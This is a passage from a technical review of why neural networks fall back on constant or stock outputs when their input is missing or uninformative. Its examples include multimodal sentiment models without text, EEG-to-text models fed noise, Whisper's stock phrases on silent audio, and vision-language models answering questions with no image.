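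Transformers can also produce a constant output through attention, which takes a weighted average of the items in the model's context. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses models that read a table of labeled examples and predict the label of a new row. If the row is so unusual that attention weights all the examples equally, the average no longer depends on the row. Every such row gets the same prediction, and the model's accuracy on these rows is the share that belong to the predicted class. The prediction is the model's output for an unweighted average of the examples, and it need not match the label frequencies.

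### What the theorems prove

Kang and colleagues also analyse a simplified network mathematically. It sorts inputs into two classes, has no biases, and uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. It is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a positive factor multiplies its output by a fixed power of that factor. The analysis assumes that gradient descent takes infinitely small steps and continues until the network fits all the training examples.

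If there are enough of those examples and the network fits them by a clear margin, familiar inputs must produce features of at least a certain average length at every layer. For unfamiliar inputs, Kang and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that training favours weights that respond to very few directions when a network is deeper and wider than its task requires. They conclude that each layer has essentially one such direction, and that the output must be small if unfamiliar features have little component along it at any layer. The measurements support the hypothesis that unfamiliar features meet this condition.

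The theorem's bound is too loose to prove that the output collapses. If unfamiliar features have a component of size ε along the main direction, the bound for a very deep network is about C₀(ε + 1), where C₀ limits the combined strength of the layers. But the network's output can never be larger than C₀, because its inputs have a length of at most 1. The measured shrinkage is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than the theorem is.

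Another theorem covers networks whose only bias is added to the output. With labels of −1 and +1, this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. If those examples have the same class balance as the whole training set, the bias favours the more common class, as the optimal constant does. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that balance. If 60% of all training examples are positive but most of those closest to the boundary are negative, the bias is negative.

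### Learning the constant first

The order in which networks learn may help explain why their biases end up near the optimal constant. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that networks first learn to give every input the average label, and only later learn to tell inputs apart.

Suppose a model has one bias, and one weight for a word that occurs in a tenth of the clips. Every clip affects the bias, but only a tenth of them affect the weight. If the average label is far from zero, the bias can get close to that average before the weight has changed much.

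Rubruck and colleagues prove that linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers, learn the constant output first when they have biases and train on squared error. The proof assumes a kind of symmetry in the data, where every example's input has the same total similarity to all the inputs in the dataset, and every label has the same total similarity to all the labels. In experiments, convolutional networks trained on images of digits, objects and faces also tended toward the constant output early in learning, as did people who spent three days learning which plants went with which planets.

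This effect can occur without biases. Convolutional networks that lacked them also learned the constant first on ordinary images of digits, which overlap a good deal. The effect disappeared when Rubruck and colleagues rearranged the images so that different digits no longer overlapped.

Heavily erased clips overlap even more, because they consist mostly of the same placeholders. A model that trains on them should learn a shared answer early, and it may gain little by changing that answer later. This is less certain for models that train on complete clips, because their biases may reach the average label early but later training can move them again.

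### When outputs move away from the constant

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. The first involves adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to make a classifier fail. Outputs were further from the optimal constant on altered digits than on ordinary digits, even though the altered set had a higher unfamiliarity score. The second involves a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant, but speckling them with impulse noise made it predict older ages. The researchers suspect the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

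In both cases the features grew longer instead of shrinking. This fits the proposed mechanism, but it means an unfamiliar input doesn't always produce a weak signal. [UNK] has its own learned vector in BERT, so a sentence made mostly of [UNK] might also push the features in a definite direction, as the noise did in the age model.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes networks whose outputs grow without limit. The researchers trained small networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. A ReLU network continues in a straight line with roughly the slope it had at the edge of the training range, so at x = 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36. With GELU, a smoother activation function common in Transformers, the output kept growing in both directions, reaching about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

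A network's output can flatten out without approaching the optimal constant. A network with the sigmoid function, which levels off at both ends, settled on about 20 in one direction and 23 in the other. The optimal constant for this task is 3 if the training points were evenly spread.

Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference from Kang and colleagues' results to the type of network, citing high-dimensional inputs, normalisation layers, and outputs with a limited range, such as probabilities. The limited range can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier could also give one class a probability of nearly 100% on a strange input, and Kang and colleagues' regression models had no such limit on the mean they predicted.

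Sentiment models share some of these features with the networks that settle on a constant. Their inputs have many dimensions, and BERT contains normalisation layers. Filling the audio and video with zeros also removes large values, unlike the jump from x = 3 to x = 200, which creates one. The models are therefore likely to output a constant, but these similarities don't determine which one.

### Which constant the MOSI models reach

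Self-MM's default on MOSI is useful for testing where defaults come from because the training and test sets have different class balances. Zhang and colleagues describe the default as "weakly negative", which is the largest class in the test set but not a prominent one in training. It could come from the training mean or median, from the most common training class, or from how the network happens to respond to placeholders.

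The class name doesn't show exactly where Self-MM's default lies on the scale, but the model's scores help narrow it down. Self-MM's mean absolute error at r = 0.9 is 1.353. NIAT, whose default without text seems to be about −2, has an error of 2.056, so Self-MM's answers are probably around −1 or closer to zero. Self-MM's seven-class accuracy is 18.3%, between the 15.5% for always answering 0 and the roughly 21% for always answering −1. Outputs around −0.5 would produce an accuracy in that range, since some would round to 0 and others to −1.

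Self-MM trains on absolute error, so the constant that minimizes its training loss is the median training label. That median is positive because more than half of the training labels are positive, but Self-MM's default output is negative.

The mean doesn't fit well either. To round to −1, it would have to be about −0.5 or lower. If the positive training clips averaged +1.5, all the other clips, including the neutral ones, would have to average about −2.7, which is near the end of the scale.

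It is also doubtful that the models fall back on the most common class, because another class may well be more common in training than the one they output. More importantly, these models learn to predict scores, and their losses don't reward them for naming the most common class. In the example with five labels, always answering −2, the most common label, gives an average absolute error of 2.4, against 1.8 for the median. Zhang and colleagues explain lazy behaviour by class frequencies, but that explanation would suit a classifier better than a model that predicts a score, and their own model, LNLN, trains on squared error.

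These explanations are hard to tell apart on MOSEI and SIMS. In the MOSEI test set, the median label is exactly 0, and neutral is also the most common class after rounding. In the SIMS test set, more than half of the labels are negative, so the median is negative, and weakly negative clips are common. If the training sets have a similar balance, the models' usual defaults on these datasets match both the median and a common class.

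A model trained only on complete clips has never seen a clip made entirely of placeholders ([UNK] and zeros), so its output for one may vary with the random seed, whereas the training median is the same for every seed. Self-MM's default output seems to have varied this way when the text and a second modality were missing.

Different architectures could still shift their predictions in the same direction, because they share a pre-trained BERT and so start with the same vector for [UNK]. This would help explain why the predictions of Self-MM, TETFN and TFR-Net all moved toward negative. Of the three explanations, this one fits the MOSI results best, though partly because it would fit almost any default output.

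For LNLN, the explanations should largely agree. Its training includes heavily erased clips, and squared error pushes its predictions towards the mean training label when a clip contains no useful information. Its output for placeholders should therefore be close to that mean.

Zhang and colleagues left out r = 1.0, but running each model at that rate would measure its response to placeholders directly. Researchers could use several seeds and compare that output with the default at r = 0.9 and with the mean, median and most common class of the training labels. If the default changed from seed to seed along with the output at r = 1.0, the training labels alone could not explain it.

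Researchers could also change the placeholders without retraining, for example by using BERT's [MASK] token instead of [UNK], or average audio features instead of zeros. If the default output depends only on the training labels, it should hardly change. To test whether the default follows the mean or the median of those labels, they could retrain the model after raising only the highest labels, which changes the mean but not the median.

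Measuring the length of the features at each layer would then test the mechanism. If the features shrink as r rises, the biases probably set the default output, as Kang and colleagues propose. If the features stay the same length or grow, the network is more likely processing [UNK] as a meaningful word.

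## Why losing the text does most of the damage

At a missing rate of 0.9, the sentiment models lose most of the text, the audio and the video all at once. To find out which loss matters most, Zhang and colleagues removed one modality at a time from LNLN's input on MOSI. These scores are averages over the ten missing rates:

| Input to LNLN | Acc-7 | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
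| All three modalities | 34.26 | 1.046 | 0.527 |
| No text | 16.30 | 1.399 | 0.033 |
| No audio | 33.51 | 1.064 | 0.535 |
| No video | 33.53 | 1.064 | 0.536 |

Without text, LNLN scores about the same as a model that ignores the clips, but its scores hardly change without audio or video. If nearly all the usable signal is in the text, models will fail together when they lose it, even if they combine the modalities in different ways.

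### How much audio and video add

The other seven models depend on the text just as heavily. When Zhang and colleagues removed the audio and video but left the text intact, no model's correlation on MOSI fell by more than 0.006, and all eight stayed between 0.758 and 0.794. When they removed only the text, the correlations dropped to between 0.075 and 0.171.

Audio and video can still affect a model's answers without improving them. Replacing both with zeros lowers ALMT's seven-class accuracy from 42.4% to 36.5% and raises its mean absolute error from 0.752 to 0.864, but its correlation stays at 0.77. The zeros apparently shift or stretch ALMT's outputs but barely change how it ranks the clips. Accuracy alone would therefore make audio and video look more informative than they are.

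Researchers had noticed this kind of dependence before the 2024 comparison. In *Analyzing Modality Robustness in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed simple checks of a trained model's robustness and applied them to five models on two datasets. They found that the models were highly sensitive to a single modality and that training could make them more robust without lowering their original performance. Lin and colleagues describe this training as dropping parts of the text or adding noise to it.

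In *MissBench*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2026) removed whole modalities from randomly chosen clips, in both training and testing, and varied which modality was missing most often. The table gives correlations on MOSI. Clips lose about 30% of their modalities on average in every column, so the results can separate the effect of losing text from the effect of losing data in general.

| Model | Each missing from 30% of clips | Text missing from 60% | Video missing from 60% | Audio missing from 60% |
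| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMIN | 0.543 | 0.425 | 0.635 | 0.622 |
| GCNet | 0.453 | 0.346 | 0.507 | 0.516 |
| RedCore | 0.509 | 0.393 | 0.578 | 0.593 |
| MCE | 0.547 | 0.413 | 0.613 | 0.611 |
| Ada2I | 0.494 | 0.234 | 0.562 | 0.557 |
| OGM-GE | 0.450 | 0.278 | 0.537 | 0.531 |

Every model does best in the last two columns, where only 20% of clips lack text. In those columns, it makes little difference whether audio or video is missing more often.

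For four of the models, the presence or absence of text explains nearly the whole pattern. If a model uses the text when it is present and gives the average answer when it is missing, its correlation should be proportional to the square root of the share of clips that have text. When that share falls from 80% to 40%, MMIN's correlation should fall from about 0.63 to 0.44, and the measured value is 0.425. The predictions for GCNet, RedCore and MCE are also within about 0.02 of the measured values. Ada2I and OGM-GE fall well below their predictions, although both are designed to stop one modality from dominating training.

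### What the models have in common

The eight models in the 2024 comparison all learn from the same human labels, and Zhang and colleagues describe a single set of input features, from BERT, Librosa and OpenFace. No model can recover a cue that these tools discard. LNLN trains on squared error and Self-MM on absolute error, so a common loss function can't explain why the models fail together.

Some of the designs also overlap, since TETFN is partly based on Self-MM and LNLN builds on ALMT. ALMT uses the text as its query, so if the text is all [UNK], the query is nearly the same for every clip. The voice can still change the result, but the speaker's words no longer affect which parts of the voice ALMT weights most. LNLN's substitute for missing text doesn't seem to help, because its correlation without text is lower than ALMT's (0.075 against 0.139).

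Results from Lin and colleagues suggest that the text encoder matters more than the method of combining modalities. With text alone and a BERT encoder, 22 of the 26 methods they tested on MOSI have an F1 between 80% and 86%. When they ran nine of these 22 with the larger DeBERTaV3 encoder, all nine scored between 86.9% and 89.6%, higher than every method that uses BERT.

### How text comes to dominate training

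During training, each weight changes in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would reduce the loss. Once the model has removed most of the error by using the text, the audio and video weights receive smaller gradients. Researchers call this modality competition, and it can cause modality laziness.

Suppose that the label, a text cue and a voice cue each have mean 0 and variance 1. The text cue has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and the voice cue has a correlation of 0.3. The cues are related only through the label, so their correlation with each other is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. A model predicts a × text + b × voice and trains on squared error. The gradient pushes b upwards with a strength proportional to

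0.3 − 0.24a − b

At the start, a and b are both 0, so the push on b is 0.3. If a reaches 0.8 while b is still near 0, the push falls to 0.11. Training eventually settles at b = 0.11, whereas a model trained on the voice alone would reach 0.30.

If the text cue disappears, the model's answers are only about 40% as large as they should be, but they still have a correlation of 0.3 with the labels because correlation ignores scale. Small weights alone therefore can't explain why LNLN's correlation is close to zero without text.

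A real network has a harder task because it must first build a useful voice cue from many raw measurements. In a dataset as small as MOSI, chance patterns can hide a weak signal. With MOSI's 1,284 training clips, a measurement unrelated to the labels typically has a correlation of about 0.03 with them by chance. With MOSEI's 16,326 clips, that chance correlation is typically below 0.01.

Early stopping may make losing the text more damaging. Zhang and colleagues used it for LNLN, ending training once the model stopped improving on held-out clips. Improvement depends mostly on the text, so training may end before the audio and video parts have learned much.

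The argument differs slightly for Self-MM, because the gradient of absolute error depends on whether an answer is too high or too low, not on how far off it is. The gradient on the voice weights still shrinks on average, because the direction of the remaining errors is less and less related to the voice.

Competition probably doesn't fully explain why Self-MM does poorly without text, however. It trains on a separate label for each modality, so good answers from the text can't remove the error on the audio and video labels. Yet its correlation on MOSI without text is only 0.129. The layers that combine the modalities may still have learned to rely on the text, or the audio and video features may contain little to learn.

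### Gradients under unequal missing rates

Pham and colleagues measured gradients during training, but their main index is a poor test of competition. They averaged the training loss separately over clips with text, clips with audio and clips with video. For each average, they calculated the size of the gradient across the whole model and tracked how much it changed from one training step to the next. Their Modality Learning Index (MLI) is higher when these changes differ between modalities.

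With complete data, the three averages cover the same clips, so MLI is zero even for a model that uses only text. MLI can rise just because the three sets of clips differ, or because one set is so small that its average fluctuates. Unequal missing rates make both more likely.

On IEMOCAP, MLI is higher with unequal missing rates than with equal ones in all nine comparisons (three models at three average rates). On MOSEI, it is higher in only three of nine. Some of the printed values are also doubtful, because two of RedCore's three pairs of values on IEMOCAP reappear as GCNet's on MOSI, with the same standard deviations.

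Pham and colleagues also describe "language-locking", in which text comes to dominate training and its gradient fluctuates the most. But in their extreme setting, text is missing from 90% of clips, compared with 80% for video and 40% for audio. The average gradient for text therefore covers the fewest clips and would probably fluctuate the most even if text didn't dominate training.

A separate, more direct measurement of RedCore on IEMOCAP showed that text changes the model's weights more than audio or video does when the modalities are missing at unequal rates. This fits the idea of competition between modalities, but the size of the text features could also explain it. They have 1,024 numbers per word, against 342 per video frame and 130 per audio frame.

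Pham and colleagues give contradictory definitions of their other index, the Modality Equity Index. According to the text, a high value means that the modalities contribute equally, but the printed formula gives a high value when one modality dominates. GCNet and RedCore have high values on MOSI and low ones on IEMOCAP. Pham and colleagues conclude that the models use the modalities more evenly on MOSI. If the formula is right, one modality dominates on MOSI, which fits the ablation results much better.

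### Larger text encoders

Lin and colleagues report that a larger text encoder can widen the gap between results with and without text. They suggest that a stronger encoder makes a model rely more on text and learn less from the other modalities.

Their F1 scores on MOSI are an unreliable measure of this gap, because a constant answer can score either 25% or 42% depending on its sign. By that measure, the gap for EUAR, a method that weights modalities by their uncertainty, shrinks from 60 points to 40. Correlations on MOSEI give a clearer picture:

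| Method | Text only, BERT | Text only, DeBERTaV3 | Audio and video, BERT version | Audio and video, DeBERTaV3 version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRA | 0.741 | 0.806 | 0.453 | 0.436 |
| MMIN | 0.761 | 0.780 | 0.431 | 0.434 |
| TFR-Net | 0.744 | 0.789 | 0.414 | 0.429 |
| GMD | 0.765 | 0.799 | 0.427 | 0.380 |
| EUAR | 0.752 | 0.797 | 0.427 | 0.385 |

The gap widens for all five methods, but not always because the model uses audio and video less well. For MMIN and TFR-Net, the results without text improve a little, and the gap widens only because the results with text improve more. GMD and EUAR fit that explanation better, since about half of the increase in their gaps comes from worse results without text.

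### Models that lose an image

*Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on text and images with models trained on text alone. It tested nine model variants on three tasks: detecting hateful memes, classifying medical X-ray cases, and judging whether a sentence fits a picture. When the image was missing at test time, the text-only model had the higher F1 in all 27 combinations of variant and task, by 0.03 to 15.5 points.

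The largest difference is on SNLI-VE, the sentence-and-picture task. One model that combines text and image through attention has an F1 of 86.6% with both inputs and 66.4% without the image. The matching text-only model scores 81.9%, so the missing image information can account for only about 5 of the 20 points lost. The other 15 come from how the jointly trained model handles the remaining text. Averaged over all 27 combinations, removing the image lowers the score by 4.7 points, and using a text-only model instead would avoid 3.3 points of that loss.

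These results show that joint training can leave a model worse at using the remaining input, but weak gradients need not be the cause. The text-only models were trained with an empty image input, whereas the jointly trained models first received one during testing. Sui and colleagues removed most of this disadvantage by training the attention model on examples both with and without images, which raised its F1 without the image to 79.9%, close to the text-only score.

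They also traced part of the penalty to the layers where text and image interact. For each layer, they found the main input directions its weights respond to, then measured how far these had rotated from those of the text-only model. Larger rotations went with larger losses, with a correlation of 0.91 after adjusting for differences between model families. Rotating one layer's directions back towards those of the text-only model raised the attention model's F1 from 66.4% to 74.4% and lowered its score with both inputs by only 0.1 points. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because changing those weights recovered some of the lost performance.

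Training with masked inputs seems to help less when text is the missing modality. Lin and colleagues trained BBFN, MTMD and ALMT with random masking, following Hazarika and colleagues, but without text all three still get the same F1 on MOSI as a model that always gives the same answer. The audio and video in MOSI may be less informative than the text that remained in the image experiments.

### Too little information, or information never learned

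The clearest way to tell these explanations apart is to train a model on audio and video alone, then compare it with a jointly trained model that has lost its text. If the two do equally badly, the audio and video features probably contain little that such a model can learn. If the model trained without text does much better, joint training is the cause of the other model's poor performance.

Pham and colleagues report that GCNet classifies four emotions in the IEMOCAP dataset with 68.6% accuracy when given only audio and video. Its accuracy is 74.6% with audio and text, and 78.3% with video and text. Voices and faces clearly carry a lot of information in IEMOCAP, but the emotions are acted, so the result may not apply to people reviewing films.

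For the sentiment datasets, the evidence is less direct. Three models appear in both the 2024 comparison and the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, with different audio and video features. Their correlations without text are:

| Model | Dataset | Librosa and OpenFace | ImageBind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALMT | MOSI | 0.139 | 0.054 |
| TFR-Net | MOSI | 0.167 | 0.121 |
| LNLN | MOSI | 0.075 | 0.076 |
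| ALMT | MOSEI | 0.071 | 0.362 |
| TFR-Net | MOSEI | 0.163 | 0.414 |
| LNLN | MOSEI | 0.156 | 0.441 |

On MOSEI, all three models do far better with ImageBind features, so the older features were probably a large part of the problem. But the training procedures also differed, and because ImageBind is general-purpose, its features may reflect the setting or the speaker as well as the emotion.

On MOSI, the ImageBind features don't help any of the three, but other methods get more out of them. Without text, IMDer and GCNet reach correlations of 0.386 and 0.385, about five times LNLN's. GCNet trains with missing data and can use neighbouring clips from the same review, which could explain its result. IMDer followed the benchmark's rule against assuming in training what would be missing, so its result is better evidence that LNLN leaves information unused. But IMDer's F1 is only 55.1%, little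 better than chance, which suggests that it ranks clips by sentiment better than it separates positive from negative ones.

Dataset size may explain why LNLN learns so much more from ImageBind features on MOSEI than on MOSI. MOSEI has almost 13 times as many training clips, with the same kind of labels. But it also has more varied speakers and topics, so the clips themselves may be more informative. Training LNLN on a random sample of 1,284 MOSEI clips would test whether size is the reason. If its correlation without text fell from 0.44 to around 0.1, MOSI's small size would be enough to explain LNLN's failure on MOSI.

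## Generative models given noise, silence or no image

A sentiment model returns one number, so a constant default is easy to spot. A generative model writes a sentence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the input and the tokens already written. If the input contributes nothing, the model can still use the earlier tokens to produce a fluent sentence of a kind common in its training. Two models with nearly the same default may write different sentences, because one different word near the start changes what is likely to follow.

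### Brain recordings and random noise

EEG-to-text models are meant to turn electrical activity recorded from the scalp into the sentence a person is reading. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a common design in which one network processes the EEG features for each word and a pre-trained language model, BART, generates the sentence. They also tried PEGASUS and T5 in place of BART. The recordings came from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles, and the test sentences did not appear in training.

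The researchers trained each model once on EEG and once on random numbers, then tested both versions on both kinds of input. The table gives BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of the model's words that also occur in the correct sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | BART | PEGASUS | T5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 8.47 | 16.64 |
| EEG | noise | 13.87 | 8.58 | 15.42 |
| noise | EEG | 14.05 | 9.12 | 15.95 |
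| noise | noise | 14.22 | 9.06 | 15.54 |

The BART model given only noise scored slightly higher than the one given only EEG recordings. Only T5's results hint at some use of the EEG, since it scored 1.1 points higher than its all-noise version. On a second combination of datasets, the difference was 0.5 points. Jo and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

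The EEG and noise versions both often defaulted to the opening "He was", whatever the person had been reading. When the correct text was a lukewarm comment from a film review, the EEG version wrote, "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The noise version wrote that he was educated at the University of Virginia. About two thirds of the training examples came from Wikipedia, which has many biographies, so "He was" is a likely opening when a model can't tell which sentence it should write. The rest of the sentence varies between inputs, but in the noise version that variation can't carry information about what the person read.

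Earlier studies had reported much better scores because they tested with teacher forcing, in which the evaluation code gives the model the correct word to continue from after each step, whatever the model wrote. Teacher forcing raised BART's BLEU-1 to between 39% and 40% for both EEG and noise. In one example, the EEG and noise versions produced the same garbled line, presumably because both were continuing from the same correct words. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several representative systems still need teacher forcing to produce output that researchers can meaningfully assess.

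### Recordings without speech

Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, sometimes writes words when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that the correct transcript in this case is empty, so any text is an error.

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave the large-v3 version of Whisper 301,317 recordings of animals, machines, weather, artificial noise and silence. It wrote words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of these outputs, "thanks for watching" made up another 10.3%, and the ten most common outputs together made up just over half.

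Whisper produced a few phrases much more often than others, but its output was far from constant. Across all the recordings, the most common result was no words, and "thank you" appeared for only about one recording in ten. Whisper produced 41,231 different texts, of which 39,961 appeared only once.

Barański and colleagues trace the stock phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts, which also explains outputs such as "subtitles by the amara org community". If subtitles often include thanks to viewers during closing music or silence, Whisper could learn to produce such phrases specifically when it detects no speech. The default would then reflect the text that accompanied silence in training rather than the most common text overall. Consistent with this, when the researchers added silence to recordings of speech, 67.5% of the errors they detected contained a phrase from their list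 of stock phrases, compared with 21.6% when they added other sounds.

The length of a recording also affects Whisper's output. The researchers cut or joined 200 recordings to fixed lengths. Whisper produced text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the thirty-second versions. At each length, fewer than a third of these texts matched what Whisper had produced for the original recording. The output therefore depends on the input, but through its length, which is unrelated to speech.

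Whisper's stock phrases can be avoided. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes a change to the model itself that removes more than 80% of these errors without making it worse at recognising speech. But all these results come from one family of models, so we can't tell from them whether unrelated speech recognisers would produce the same phrases.

### Comparing the true image, a corrupted image and no image

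A vision-language model receives an image and a question and writes an answer. Researchers test whether the image affects the answer by asking the same question with the true image, with a corrupted one and with none. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that an answer given with an image doesn't directly show whether the model used it, so researchers have to infer this from the comparison.

A changed answer shows that the image, or its absence, had some effect. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the model may have failed to use the image, the question alone may have been enough to produce the answer, or the undamaged part of the image may still have shown the answer.

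*GeoPID* (2026) separates some of these cases by sorting questions about science diagrams into those that can be answered from the text alone and those that need the picture. With a blank image, models got 89.1% of the first kind right but only 29.2% of the second, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Even a model with perfect vision would probably give the same answer to a question of the first kind when the image is blank.

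*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open models on several benchmarks, including POPE, in which the model must say whether a named object is in the picture.

| Input | Accuracy on POPE, lowest to highest model |
| --- | --- |
| True image | 94–98% |
| 75% of the image blacked out | 76–81% |
| Image mixed with 75% noise | 54–75% |
| No image | 50–57% |

The models use the image, since they score close to chance without it, but they rely heavily on the scene around the object in question. When asked about objects that were present, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" 99% of the time with the original image and 94% of the time after the researchers blacked out the object. This differs from giving a constant answer, because the surroundings are evidence of the object, as a kitchen is of a sink. Answering "yes" is clearly a failure when the image contradicts it, yet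 six models still did so in 27% to 63% of cases after the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one.

The choice of blank input can reverse the result. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested models that choose a driving action from a picture of the road. SmolVLM kept the same action on 90% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but on only 10% when there was no image at all. It seems to react more to the presence of an image than to its content. MiniCPM-V-4.5, by contrast, changed its action on every frame when the image was blank, but kept it in 98.6% of comparisons that apparently used a different road scene. A test with only blank images would have made it look highly responsive to the road.

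Such comparisons also need a baseline for random variation. Kimi K3, another model in that study, gave different answers 79% of the time when it received exactly the same image twice, so a changed answer from that model is weak evidence that the image caused the change.

### Identical answers from different models

The most direct parallel with the sentiment models is in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which tests models on computer-generated objects made of 10 to 15 blocks. Without images, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, which come from different developers, all answered "3" every time they were asked to count visible floors. All three also answered "0" every time on a task with two possible answers, about whether colours are connected. These constant answers scored 43% on the first task and 51% on the second. With images, twelve open models averaged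 55.8% and 53.1%, so on the second task they scored only about two points higher than the constant answer.

Here the models have the same answers, including the wrong ones, and not just the same accuracy. The cause is less certain. Each prompt contains an example of the expected response format, and the researchers found that another model, Grok-4.20, sometimes based its answer on that example. If the example for visible floors contained a 3, the shared prompt could explain why the models gave the same answer. Changing the number in the example would test this. On another task, each of the three models also repeated a single answer, but that answer differed between models.

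A model that always gives the same answer can get a perfect score. In one version of a task about volume, the correct choice was always the third of five. Without any image, Gemma4-31B chose the third option every time and scored 100%.

Several of the models that Lan and colleagues tested on POPE also gave identical answers when there was no image, responding "no" to every question. Models responded differently to noise, however, when the researchers added an "unknown" option. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for about 80% of very noisy images but never when the image was absent. LLaVA-1.5-7B never chose it in either case.

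*OneScene-Bench* (2026) found similar differences among newer models. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B answered every question when given no image. Gemma-4-31B refused to answer 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations, but only 21 of 700 counting questions, so its response to a missing image depends on the type of question.

Models can disagree in many more ways when questions are open-ended. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading commercial models of late 2025 about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When asked to name an object in the sky, three models answered Saturn, Mars and the Moon.

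These examples don't prove that each model has its own default. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, repeating each request 200 times, and it gave a wide range of answers. When answers vary this much, two models with exactly the same range of answers would often disagree on a single try. Comparing models properly would require many answers from each model to each question.

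### A default for each question

A vision-language model without its image still has the whole question, unlike a sentiment model given a heavily erased clip. Its answers can therefore vary widely across a benchmark even if images have no effect on them. The equivalent of a constant prediction is an answer that stays the same when the question is fixed and the image changes. Such answers were easy to see in the tests with blocks because the questions in each task were much the same for a hundred different objects.

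The text of a complete question can also reveal a lot about the answer. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. High accuracy without an image may therefore come from clues the question writers left in the text, rather than from guesswork.

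The same researchers report that leading models keep 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images are missing. Their counts for three models on three of these benchmarks imply a wider range, from 47% to 75%. Some of the remaining accuracy is luck, because a model can guess some multiple-choice answers correctly.

To remove questions that don't need images, Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that at least one of three models answered correctly without the image. On the questions left in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. GPT-5.1 may often give the same answer with and without the image, which would lower its accuracy because it had answered all the remaining questions incorrectly without the image. The remaining questions may also be harder.

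The filter also removes questions that models answer correctly by luck. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule to five models and found that it would discard 61% of the paper's multiple-choice questions. It would have discarded 70% if all five models had guessed at random.

Ahmed and colleagues also explain why ordinary training does little to make a model use some images. They compare the training loss of the best model that uses the image with that of the best model that answers from the question alone. The difference is the mutual information between the answer and the image, given the question. If 95% of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow, and the picture always settles the colour, ignoring the picture raises the loss by only 0.20 nats per question. If the question is about a car that is equally likely to be any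 of four colours, ignoring the picture raises the loss by 1.39 nats.

This explains why models neglect an image they have, but not what they answer when the image is missing. Ordinary training doesn't directly determine that answer, as with sentiment models trained only on complete clips. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had received a typical image for that question. They assume this rather than prove it, but it would explain why Gemini-3-Pro diagnosed diseases more often than it called the missing scans normal. Scans that people discuss online or include in datasets probably show disease more often than routine scans do.

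Their experiments give stronger evidence that training can change the default. They retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples, where the correct response to a blank or wrong image was to refuse. The table shows how often the model then answered as if the image supported the question.

| Examples used in retraining | Blank image | Wrong image, same subject area | Wrong image, other subject area |
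| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| Correct and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Correct, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% |

Training on blank images taught the model to refuse blank images and almost nothing else. Training on all four kinds worked much better, but it also made the model fail to answer 22.2% of questions that came with the correct image, up from 1.6%.

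Text-only language models behave similarly. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses it learned for unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning. Changing those responses to "I don't know" can also change the model's answers to other unfamiliar questions. The optimal constant solution depends on the labels of the whole training set, whereas a language model's default output may be strongly influenced by a small group of examples that the model could not interpret. Whisper's stock phrases would fit this account if they came from subtitles that accompanied silence.

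## Failure of learning or robustness

Researchers usually call a model robust if its scores drop little as its input gets worse. A model that always gives the same output meets this definition better than any model that uses its input, because its score doesn't depend on the input. Those who see lazy behaviour as a failure use a stricter definition, under which a robust model keeps using whatever evidence remains.

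### A score that comes from the labels

A model that outputs +0.05 for every clip gets 277 of 656 non-neutral test clips right on MOSI (42.2%) and 2,284 of 3,634 on MOSEI (62.9%). Its weighted F1 is 25.1% on MOSI and 48.5% on MOSEI. If it output −0.05 instead, it would do better on MOSI (57.8%) than on MOSEI (37.1%). Trained models have produced such scores when given no text, including DMD on MOSI and MISA on MOSEI.

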